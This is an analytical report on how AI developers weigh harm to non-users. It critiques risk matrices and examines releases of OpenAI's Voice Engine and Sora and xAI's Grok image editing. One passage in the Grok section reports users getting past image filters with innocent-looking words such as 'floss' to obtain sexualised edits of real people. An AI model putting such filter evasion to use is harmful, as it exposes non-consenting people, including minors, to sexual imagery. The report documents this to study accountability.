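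But the matrix separated the low risks from the medium ones in the actual data. Vatanpour and colleagues found reversed rankings only after adding four invented infections that fitted the same pattern. Cox's worst case is therefore possible with realistic numbers, though a particular set of hazards may not include it.

The study also shows how much the calculated risk depends on the severity numbers. Vatanpour and colleagues judged HIV to be 1,000 times as severe as Epstein–Barr virus, which most adults carry without serious illness. Because Epstein–Barr virus was 900,000 times as common among blood donors, its calculated risk was still 900 times that of HIV. If this seems absurd, either the severity numbers or the multiplication could be at fault, and the result alone does not show which.

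### Choosing what to put in the matrix

Someone has to choose the levels of likelihood and severity before multiplying them. Cox argues that this choice cannot be objective when a harm has uncertain consequences, and that two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

Suppose a voice tool leads to 200,000 frauds a year. Nearly all the victims lose less than $10,000, but 100 of them lose $1.1 million each. On the company's scales, the small frauds score 1 × 5 = 5 and the large ones 3 × 2 = 6. A hurried rater might multiply the 3 for the worst losses by the 5 for the total number of frauds and get 15, as if all 200,000 victims had lost more than $1 million.

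A team can also change a score by dividing a harm into parts. If it listed the victims of feature A under ten kinds of scam with 90,000 victims each, none of the ten would reach level 5, and the matrix has no step for adding them together. An international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues lists this among the method's limitations, because no number of low risks adds up to a medium one. The standard also says that ratings tend to vary significantly between raters.

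In *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment*, Hubbard and Evans (2010) extend the criticism to scoring methods in general. They review research showing that people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase, such as "very likely", and make systematic errors when judging risks. They conclude that the benefit people see in these methods is probably an illusion in most cases. For example, a team may think it agrees that voice-cloning fraud is "likely" when one member means a 55% chance and another means 95%.

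### The defence of the matrix

A product team can fill in a risk matrix in a single meeting without a statistician, and doing so gets people from different departments to say what they think could go wrong. Vatanpour and colleagues value this discussion and do not want organisations to abandon matrices, provided that the results inform decisions rather than determine them. *The Matrix Reloaded*, a guide from the risk consultancy Risktec, also credits matrices with helping people reach a common understanding.

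A matrix can also be used to sort harms roughly. If one harm is in a higher band than another for both likelihood and severity, its expected harm is greater, whatever labels the bands have. If harms were spread evenly over the 25 cells of a five-by-five matrix, this rule would rank about a third of pairs. It wouldn't rank features A and B, because one has more victims and the other hurts each victim more.

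Some of these faults can be fixed. Vatanpour and colleagues cite Levine's proposal to use logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. A team that used the same multiple for the likelihood and severity scales could add the level numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The scoring would then no longer systematically underrate common minor harms, although the bands would still be wide.

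There is little evidence that matrices lead to better decisions. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing an improvement and found none. When Bratvold presented the criticisms, some people in the industry replied that matrices were still good for communication. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he answered that using them meant "having the wrong conversation". Risktec supports the method but acknowledges that people can use a matrix to justify a decision they have already made. For example, a manager who wanted to release feature A would only have to choose the labels 1 to 5.

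A rater who assigns level 5 has already estimated that there will be more than 100,000 victims a year. Writing "between 200,000 and 2 million" takes little more effort and preserves information that is lost when only the level is recorded. Defenders of levels may argue that a rough method is appropriate because nobody knows the true numbers. This argument is stronger for harms such as humiliation, which have no natural unit, but multiplying levels is also hardest to justify for those harms.

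### Who bears the expected harm

Even a correct total for expected harm omits who bears the loss and whether they agreed to the risk. Suppose feature B costs 100 non-users $110 million and gives 10 million users a benefit worth $20 each, or $200 million. The benefits exceed the losses by $90 million, but the 100 non-users get none of it. The total loss would be the same if 110,000 subscribers had each lost $1,000, even though the subscribers had knowingly accepted that risk and the non-users had not.

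Some industries already let greater safety for one group offset greater risk to another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a rule called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Under such a rule, a developer could let its photo editor produce more fake nudes because it had made its voice tool harder to use for fraud. Total harm might not rise, but protecting a retired person from fraud doesn't help a 15-year-old depicted in the fake images.

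People accept some risks that others impose on them. Cars kill pedestrians who have never driven, yet most pedestrians rely on ambulances and deliveries. If everyone faces a similar small risk and shares in the benefits, each person has a reason to accept the arrangement. This argument is weaker for a photo editor that exposes teenagers to their classmates' cruelty mainly for other people's enjoyment.

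A developer could give more weight to harms that people did not agree to risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Later researchers disputed both the figure and the method. A developer that counted each dollar lost by a non-user as ten dollars, or a thousand, would have to defend that choice, but a developer that adds no weight is also choosing to count losses to users and non-users equally.

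Dollar totals also don't account for differences in wealth. If the victims of feature A start with $50,000 each and those of feature B with $2 million, and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, feature A does more than 2,000 times as much damage as feature B, compared with 74 times in dollars.

### Alternatives to the matrix

A developer can replace the matrix with ranges and simulation, with a ranking that puts severity first, or with absolute limits. These methods lead to different conclusions about the same two features.

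| Method | Feature A | Feature B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges and simulation | $730 million to $90 billion a year | $10 million to $1.2 billion a year | A is worse in about 98% of runs |
| Severity first, by loss per victim | $9,000 | $1.1 million | B comes first |
| Limit of $1 billion a year in total losses | Over | Under | A cannot go ahead |
| Limit of 50 people a year who lose over $1 million each | Under | Over | B cannot go ahead |

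**Ranges and simulation.** The developer writes down a range for each input instead of a level. Suppose it is 90% sure that the number of victims is within a factor of ten of its estimate and that the average loss is within a factor of two. A computer draws a random value for each input from these ranges, allowing for the small chance of values outside them, and multiplies victims by loss. After thousands of runs, the developer can see how widely the totals vary and how often feature A does more damage than feature B. (The figures in the table assume that the errors are independent and follow lognormal distributions, in which a tenfold overestimate is as likely as a tenfold underestimate.)

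Feature A is worse in about 98% of the simulation's runs, even though the developer knows the number of victims so poorly. The average total for feature A is about $24 billion, nearly three times the $8.1 billion from multiplying the two best guesses, because a few very bad runs raise the average. Expected harm is the average over all the possibilities, so a developer that multiplies its best guesses may seriously underestimate it.

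*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which lists 24 faults in matrices, also favours ranges and probability distributions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a framework for applying such methods to AI. It divides a scenario into steps, estimates each one with and without AI, and combines the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. But a simulation doesn't make invented ranges reliable, and its precise-looking output may persuade people to trust them. A simulation also needs a common unit, so it can't compare fraud with fake nudes.

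Under a **severity-first** approach, the developer ranks harms by how badly they affect each victim and uses likelihood only to decide between harms of similar severity, much as the UN Guiding Principles suggest. The developer doesn't have to put a value on humiliation, and minor harms to many people can't outweigh grave harms to a few.

Feature B ranks first by dollars lost per victim, even though feature A costs 74 times as much. Feature A could rank first by share of savings lost. The Principles also count the number of people affected as part of severity, and feature A has 9,000 times as many victims. A developer therefore has to decide which part of severity to prioritize before "severity first" gives a clear answer.

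This method can also use up a safety budget on harms that will almost certainly never happen. A developer can avoid that by setting a minimum likelihood, but then a severe harm just below the minimum drops out of the ranking. For AI, some caution about dropping such harms seems sensible. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) quotes advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to consider the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects", which may be substantial even if each one is unlikely.

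An absolute limit is a level of harm that the developer decides in advance not to accept, whatever the benefits. Safety engineers often use a version with three zones. They rule out intolerable risks, reduce those in the middle as far as is reasonably practicable, and accept very low risks without further work. A limit can protect non-users when millions of small benefits would otherwise outweigh the ruin of a hundred people.

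Which features a developer can release depends largely on the limit it chooses. A limit on total losses blocks feature A, a limit on the number of people who lose a fortune blocks feature B, and a developer that adopted both limits could release neither feature. The limit can't be zero risk, because any useful photo editor has some chance of producing a fake nude. The developer therefore has to set a maximum rate or probability, which means relying again on the estimates whose uncertainty made the matrix attractive.

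A developer can handle the uncertainty by adding a safety margin, as the EU's Code of Practice requires. If the developer compared the upper end of each range with the $1 billion limit, feature B would also fail, because its losses could reach $1.2 billion. The developer could then look for better evidence about the number of victims, reduce the risk, or hold the feature back.

It is also unclear how to combine limits for separate harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or how to judge a model with many risks just under their limits. AI developers mostly set these limits themselves, and they earn money from the features that the limits would stop. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, and manufacturers have to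 meet its standard.

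## Three release decisions: cloned voices, videos of real people and edited photographs

AI developers rarely explain how they weighed harm to non-users before a release, but enough documents exist on three decisions to reconstruct part of the reasoning. OpenAI built a voice cloner and held it back. It later released a video app, Sora, in which real people could at first appear only if they had opted in. xAI gave users of the social network X an easy way to edit other people's photographs, and by early January 2026 its chatbot Grok had posted millions of sexualised images.

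### A voice cloner held back

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. Given some text and a 15-second recording, the model produces speech that closely resembles the speaker's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned how different people pronounce a text by training on recordings paired with transcripts. To imitate someone new, it starts with random noise and removes it in steps until the result matches how that person would probably sound. It needs no extra training for each voice, so a scammer with access to it could clone someone's voice from one short video clip.

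OpenAI first released Voice Engine without voice cloning. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023, and in November it offered developers six preset voices based on professional voice actors. Late that year, a small group of partners began testing custom voices. Edwards (2024) reported in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices* that the company had also planned to let developers sign up for a pilot programme, but scaled back after thinking further about the ethics.

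In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on March 29, 2024, OpenAI announced that it would "preview but not widely release" the technology. The announcement refers to the "serious risks" of imitating people's voices, especially in an election year, and urges banks to stop using voices to identify customers. Among the partners' achievements, it describes how doctors in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had recorded for a school project.

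OpenAI published no estimate of how many people a wide release would hurt, or how badly. It clearly took the risk seriously, but readers can't tell whether it feared ten frauds a year or ten thousand, or whether it worried more about voters being misled than about older people being scammed.

The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They couldn't let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI added a watermark to the audio and monitored how the partners used the tool. It thought any wide release would also need a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The list would protect a president but not the grandchild in the telephone case, who would have to rely on the consent check.

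Meta had made a similar choice nine months earlier. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. It withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse, although it was publishing the weights of many other models at the time. It published a research paper and described a classifier for telling Voicebox's output from real speech. Like OpenAI, it gave no estimate of the harm it was avoiding.

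By 2026 OpenAI was offering custom voices to "eligible customers", who had to contact its sales team. The speaker had to record a fixed sentence saying they owned the voice and consented to OpenAI's use of it, and OpenAI rejected recordings that departed from the script. The customer then uploaded a second recording of the same voice, up to a minute long. Each organisation could create at most 20 voices.

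These rules would stop the scammer in the test case from using OpenAI's tool directly, because the grandchild's video clip won't contain the sentence. The scammer could forge the sentence with another company's voice cloner, but anyone who can do that doesn't need OpenAI's. A strict consent check can also exclude someone with one of the best reasons to want a cloned voice. The patient in Rhode Island had lost her fluent speech, so she might have been unable to read the sentence aloud in a voice that matched her old recording.

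OpenAI also lets all its developer customers create a voice from a written description, such as a raspy, mid-range American voice for an adult in their thirties, without a consent recording. The terms forbid impersonation and children's voices, and OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person. But a scammer who has heard the grandchild speak could describe the voice without giving a name, try several versions and keep the closest. Even a rough match might fool a frightened grandparent on a bad line. OpenAI warns that these voices may not be unique, but it gives no figure for how often one could pass for a particular person.

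There is no public count of frauds that used Voice Engine, and the FBI's figures on AI-related fraud don't identify the tool. Other companies sold voice cloning throughout the period, including ElevenLabs, which opened its service to the public in January 2023. Nobody has measured Voice Engine's marginal risk, meaning the harm a wider release would have added to what those other services already made possible, so it isn't known whether OpenAI's caution spared many people.

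### Videos of people who opt in

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025. It identified "nonconsensual use of likeness" and misleading videos as new risks and restricted the app from the first day. Users couldn't upload any video, upload a photograph showing a realistic person, or generate public figures from a written prompt. The app was also supposed to block videos of any other real person who hadn't created a "cameo", a stored copy of their own face and voice.

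OpenAI let cameo owners decide who could use their likeness, withdraw permission at any time, and see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. Sora wasn't supposed to show people who had never opened the app. Under these rules, the classmate in the school case couldn't have uploaded the 15-year-old's picture.

OpenAI tested how well its filters caught forbidden videos and how often they let harmless ones through:

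| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content showing a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Other adult sexual content | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |

The filters missed 1.60% of sexual videos with a real person's likeness and 3.96% of those without. They also blocked fewer harmless videos with a real person's likeness than without. But the prompts in one group may have been easier to catch than those in the other.

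The results leave out several of the harms most relevant to non-users. OpenAI prohibits scams, impersonation, harassment and the sexualisation of children in Sora, but published no block rate for any of them. It explains that for some kinds of misuse, a filter would need more context than the video provides. For example, a clip of a tearful young man asking for $8,000 could be a scene from a student film or part of a fraud.

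Disputes soon arose over people whom the rules had not protected. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without having opted in, because OpenAI had failed to enforce an existing rule. In October 2025 OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and strengthened its safeguards. The rules also let users freely generate historical figures, and some users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. After his estate complained, OpenAI paused depictions of him and said that representatives of other historical figures could also ask to have them left out. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, says the company was "forced to crack down" on videos of public figures.

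A dead person can't record a cameo, so for videos of the dead OpenAI accepted objections afterwards instead of requiring permission in advance. The harm falls on living relatives, who may never have used Sora. An assessor who considered only how the person in the video feels could easily miss it. None of the six categories in the table would cover it either, since a video can humiliate a dead person without being sexual, violent, political or hateful.

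By March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed the rule on uploads to let users make videos from photographs of family and friends, provided they attested that the people in them had consented. It filtered these videos more strictly than cameos, filtered pictures of anyone who looked young more strictly still, and watermarked every video that a user shared. OpenAI said it had continued to strengthen Sora's safeguards, but it gave no new block rates to support relaxing the rule.

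The attestation shifted responsibility for showing consent from the person in the video to the person making it. It might prompt an honest user to ask a friend first, but the classmate in the school case would falsely confirm that he had permission, leaving only the filters to protect the 15-year-old. OpenAI also described no way for people in uploaded photographs to see the resulting videos, whereas cameo owners could see videos that used their cameos.

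There was little time to see how well this worked, because OpenAI described the new rule on March 23, 2026, and announced the next day that it was closing Sora. The app shut down on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the last day of developer access.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, OpenAI gave its focus and growing demand for computing power as reasons, neither of which concerned the people in the videos. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that Sora was using a significant amount of computing power during an industry-wide shortage. The closure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had found the harm too great or that its safeguards had failed.

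### What xAI and X had assessed

The Grok episode is better documented because regulators could demand answers. The fullest account is *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published in June 2026. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. X Corp. runs the social network X, xAI develops Grok, and both belong to the same parent company.

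People could use Grok through its own app and website, through a private chat inside X, or by mentioning the @Grok account in a public thread on X. The account posts its answers publicly in that thread. From about April 2025, users could ask it to edit pictures. In July xAI introduced an image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving faces from the original photograph. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including those other people had posted.

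Before this, xAI had published rules against such images but no estimate of the harm the images could do. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of a person's likeness and any sexualisation of children. The threshold for catastrophic harm in its safety framework was far too high to cover such images.

X had published more, because European law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year. ECNL (2026), a civil society organisation, quotes X's method, in which "inherent risk is a function of probability and severity". X's last report before the episode (X, 2025) has a section on the spread of child sexual abuse material. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item"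 because it judged that it had the problem under control.

xAI had also written a privacy assessment of Grok, which became known through the Canadian investigation. It recognised that people could use realistic images for sexual exploitation and blackmail. It nevertheless rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given the safeguards already in place. One of these was a limit on requests from people who hadn't logged in, which was meant to ensure that xAI could trace most misuse to an account and close it.

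xAI seems to have gone wrong mainly on likelihood. Its assessment named grave harms, so it didn't overlook their severity altogether, but it imagined a few bad actors whom the company could ban one at a time. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI never considered that a large number of users might make these images at once. Under the severity-first approach of the UN Guiding Principles, xAI couldn't have used a low probability to give the problem less attention.

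xAI also missed a change in severity. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, because the account gave users another way to reach existing features and involved no new processing of data. That may be true of the data, but the account could post a fake nude in public under the victim's own photograph, where her friends and colleagues would see it.

### The surge in requests

The editing requests rose sharply on December 31, 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

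Musk's post and the sight of other people's results probably contributed more to this fourteenfold increase than the new button did. The button had already been available for about a week, and it sent users to Grok's website, whereas the Times counted images posted by Grok's account on X. That account had been editing pictures for eight months. A test of the image model in the summer could have shown that it would undress people, but not how much demand there would be.

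According to X and xAI, some users got around the filters with innocent-looking words such as "floss". *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported on January 6 that Grok still accepted undisguised requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini".

### Counting the images

Three groups examined samples of Grok's public images. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, drew a random sample and sorted it with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, published its results in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

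| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 31 – January 8 | December 29 – January 8 | December 25 – January 1 |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or covered in sexual-looking fluid | Anyone in minimal clothing |
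| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million | None |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's raw counts. Of the 20,000 images, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. The Center scaled these up to all the images Grok had posted in the period, about 4.62 million:

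12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The first total could be off by only about 1% in either direction due to chance. The estimate for children depends on far fewer images, so its range is wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range allows for mistakes by the software, which estimated people's ages from their appearance.

The estimate depends more on the Center's definitions than on its sampling. The total of 3 million includes images of men and of people in swimwear, so it would include a picture like Musk's own bikini joke. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the Center didn't say how many of the images were made without consent. Some may show the user who requested them, or no real person.

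The two totals amount to averages of about 8,300 and 11,400 sexualised images an hour. Both are higher than the *peak* rate of 6,700 an hour that Gomez and colleagues used when testing their escalation procedure, so that figure presumably came from a narrower count. A developer checking whether Grok's images had crossed a numerical threshold could get different answers depending on which of these counts it used.

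None of the counts gives the number of people depicted. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, a large, now-closed forum for fake sexual videos. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 videos per person. At that rate, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women. The real number would be higher if, as is likely, the forum's members returned to the same celebrities far more often than users of X did.

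The counts also exclude everything people made in private. xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images its app and website had produced. X could say only that, by March 6, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That number is tiny compared with the worldwide estimates, even allowing for Canada's size and a stricter definition, which is consistent with the evidence that few victims complain.

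Nobody appears to have graded the images by severity. Some showed women in bikinis, while others showed them with sex toys or drenched in fluid, and the totals count them all equally. If raters had sorted the 12,995 sexualised images in the Center's sample by how explicit they were, whether the person was recognisable and whether she seemed to be a private individual, xAI and regulators would have had a rough distribution of severity as well as a total.

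### Eleven days until the first technical limits

X and xAI say they began investigating on December 28, 2025. That same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. The companies searched for similar posts and took action against the users responsible, but they introduced their first technical limits only on January 8. The nine days that Conger and colleagues counted began after December 28 and ended no later than January 8, so nearly all of the 1.8 million images must have appeared after the companies knew about the problem.

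On January 8, xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced further limits in a statement quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user. X would also stop users from generating such pictures, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Because this block depends on the user's location, it doesn't protect a woman whose country bans such pictures from a user in a country that allows them.

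The limits had some effect. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from over half to nearly 10% by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics. X later told the Canadian investigators that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It didn't give the original number, so nobody outside the company can tell how many violations remained.

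xAI told the investigators that it had extended the blocks to the app and website on January 14, but eight days later Conger and colleagues reported that both still let people make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also described reports that the app was still undressing real people. Engadget added that on January 15 people could still open 29% of the sexualised images of children that the Center had found in its sample.

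The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law by processing people's images for this purpose without valid consent. It also found that the companies could have built strong safeguards before the launch at a comparable cost and kept the benefits of the editing tool. The Office gave no cost figures, but it didn't need precise ones to decide that the harm outweighed the benefits. It accepted that the companies had a genuine business interest in an image editor, but found that this interest did not extend to fake sexual images of people who hadn't agreed to them. A developer has a harder decision when a filter would also block many harmless edits, and the Office's report offers little guidance on that.

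The Office recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual outside audits, regular monitoring and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems. By then xAI had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and had stopped non-paying users from generating pictures in part of its app. The Office still considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had described their new safeguards but had not shown how well they worked.

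Other investigations continue. Ofcom, the British regulator, had made no finding against X by October 14, when it narrowed its case to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The case still covers X's duty to carry out a proper risk assessment. The European Commission is investigating whether X should have submitted a risk assessment of Grok's features before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*), and it hadn't decided by early December 2026. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have included it in its reports. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave a risky feature out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product.

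### Who had to show consent?

The three products differ most clearly in what someone had to do before using another person's voice or face.

| Release | Who had to show consent | When the main limits began |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine preview, 2024 | The partner, who needed the speaker's explicit permission | Before any wide release |
| Custom voices from recordings, 2026 | The speaker, in a recording | When the service opened to eligible customers |
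| Sora, September 2025 | The person shown, through a cameo | At launch, with changes for dead people after complaints |
| Sora, March 2026 | The user, by attesting to it | Looser than at launch |
| Grok, December 2025 | Nobody | On January 8, after most of the images that the Times counted |

X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that they had no process for obtaining consent and that users were mainly responsible for what they made. Musk had likewise said in public that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The threat of punishment may deter some users, but punishment comes after the victim's picture has spread.

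None of the developers published an estimate of how badly its product might hurt a non-user. OpenAI published how well its filters performed, and xAI's rating of "low" was an internal judgment that combined likelihood with severity. OpenAI's greater caution therefore can't be attributed to a better severity estimate. The company may have been more worried about its reputation, or have expected to earn little from voice cloning in 2024.

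A consent requirement can work even if the developer's estimate of harm is poor. If nobody can clone a voice without the speaker's participation, unauthorised cloning will be rare whether the average victim would lose $800 or $80,000. But the developer still needs an estimate to judge whether the requirement justifies the burden on legitimate users, such as patients who have lost their speech or families who want to animate a photograph of someone who has died.

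The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledged that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network. But X knows which account posted each picture, so it could fairly easily have addressed part of the problem. It could have limited the "Edit Image" button to users' own pictures unless the account holder allowed others to edit them, and applied the same rule to requests to @Grok. This wouldn't have protected people in photographs that somebody else had posted, but it would have let many of the women whose pictures users altered refuse beforehand.

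Three cases can't establish that consent rules or early limits prevent harm. The products differ, and Sora began with a limited number of invited users, while Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025. There are no large totals for OpenAI's products partly because nobody made a comparable count of abusive videos from Sora or frauds with Voice Engine.

xAI could have recognised the problem without any forecast, by looking at what Grok was posting. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, but even a team of that size could have checked a few random images each day. If 41% of the images were sexualised, the chance of finding none in a sample of ten was about one in 200. Images that appeared to show children were much rarer, and a reviewer would have had to look at about 600 to be 95% sure of seeing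 one.

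## When harm to others becomes a cost to the developer

A developer can estimate a harm accurately and still do little about it, because other people bear the cost. Economists call this an external cost, one that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it. If a factory dumps waste upstream of a fishing village, for example, its managers may know exactly how many fish will die, but the loss never appears in the factory's accounts.

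Suppose fraud committed with a voice cloner costs non-users $10 million a year. A consent check would prevent $8 million of those losses and cost the developer $2 million in staff and lost sales. Whether the check pays for itself depends on how much of the victims' losses the developer has to cover.

| Share of losses the developer covers | Saving from the check | Net result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
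| None | $0 | −$2 million |
| 10% | $0.8 million | −$1.2 million |
| 25% | $2 million | $0 |
| All | $8 million | +$6 million |

In every row, the check prevents the same amount of fraud, and the developer's severity estimate could be equally good. The check loses the company money in the first two rows, though managers who care about the victims may pay for it anyway.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people can sometimes solve such problems by bargaining. Future victims would gain by paying the developer $2 million for a check that saves them $8 million. But they don't yet know that they will be victims, and most have never heard of the developer. Many would also object to paying a company not to expose them to fraud.

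### Financial and impact materiality

US securities rules require listed companies to tell investors about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. Allmendinger and colleagues contrast this standard, financial materiality, with impact materiality, under which a company should also disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything.

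A thousand frauds of $8,000 come to $8 million. If a company with $10 billion in revenue had to refund every victim, it would pay less than a tenth of 1% of that revenue. Its investors would therefore have little reason to care about the frauds, though a single one matters a great deal to a grandparent who lost 40% of their savings.

Disclosure may affect safety as well as share prices. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. European sustainability rules already require companies to report on both financial and impact materiality, but none of the ten topics they cover is specifically about AI.

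### What companies told investors about 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies disclose the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies that provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident.

1. A language model assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as privacy violations or "fraud, scams and manipulation".
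2. The same model read the passages about AI in the companies' filings and recorded which risk types they disclosed.
3. The researchers compared each incident with the filings in force when it began and with the company's next regular filing. They also counted an incident as disclosed if the company reported it separately.

A human coder who checked 100 incidents and 100 passages agreed closely with the model. Only 1,901 incidents had suitable filings both before and after, mainly because most of the others did not involve a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

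| | Risk type disclosed beforehand | Not disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident and did not disclose afterward. The share was 33% for system failures, such as car crashes and false chatbot answers, and 42% for fraud, scams and manipulation. It was 98% for what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power.

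Companies appear to disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A crash can lead to a recall and a lawsuit, and a person whose privacy a company violates can complain or claim compensation. Disinformation harms the public at large, so individuals seldom have a claim. In fraud cases, the victim usually bears the loss, rather than the company whose tool or platform the scammer used.

Companies disclosed 1% of social system harms beforehand. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within each year raised that figure to 29%, so companies don't simply disclose harms at random.

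Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely seem to have learned from their own incidents. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began disclosing a risk type, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 came in a wave after the release of ChatGPT. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

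A company may disclose a risk in its filings without mentioning harm to anyone else. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company disclosed at some point, the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company, through fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. For 525, at least one passage mentioned harm to someone else.

Matching by risk type favors the companies. Microsoft's general warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as disclosing the risk that a chatbot will invent answers. Fraud shares a category with sexual imagery, as in the Delphi survey, so a company that warned investors about AI scams would count as having disclosed the risk of fake nudes. A stricter match would find more undisclosed harm. Even under a looser match, in which a warning about any AI harm counts, 26% of incidents remain undisclosed.

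The study provides less evidence about malicious use than the 42% figure suggests. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because many reports don't identify the company whose AI was involved. The fraud figure therefore comes from fewer than 100 incidents, all involving an identifiable company, and companies that can't be identified have even less reason to expect to pay for the harm.

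The study also omits several important developers, including OpenAI, which was a private company, and Anthropic, which had not yet filed publicly. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study covers what companies disclosed, not what they paid or what their safety teams considered. Companies write filings for investors, so a harm missing from them may still have influenced a release decision.

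### Who is harmed in Anthropic's prospectus?

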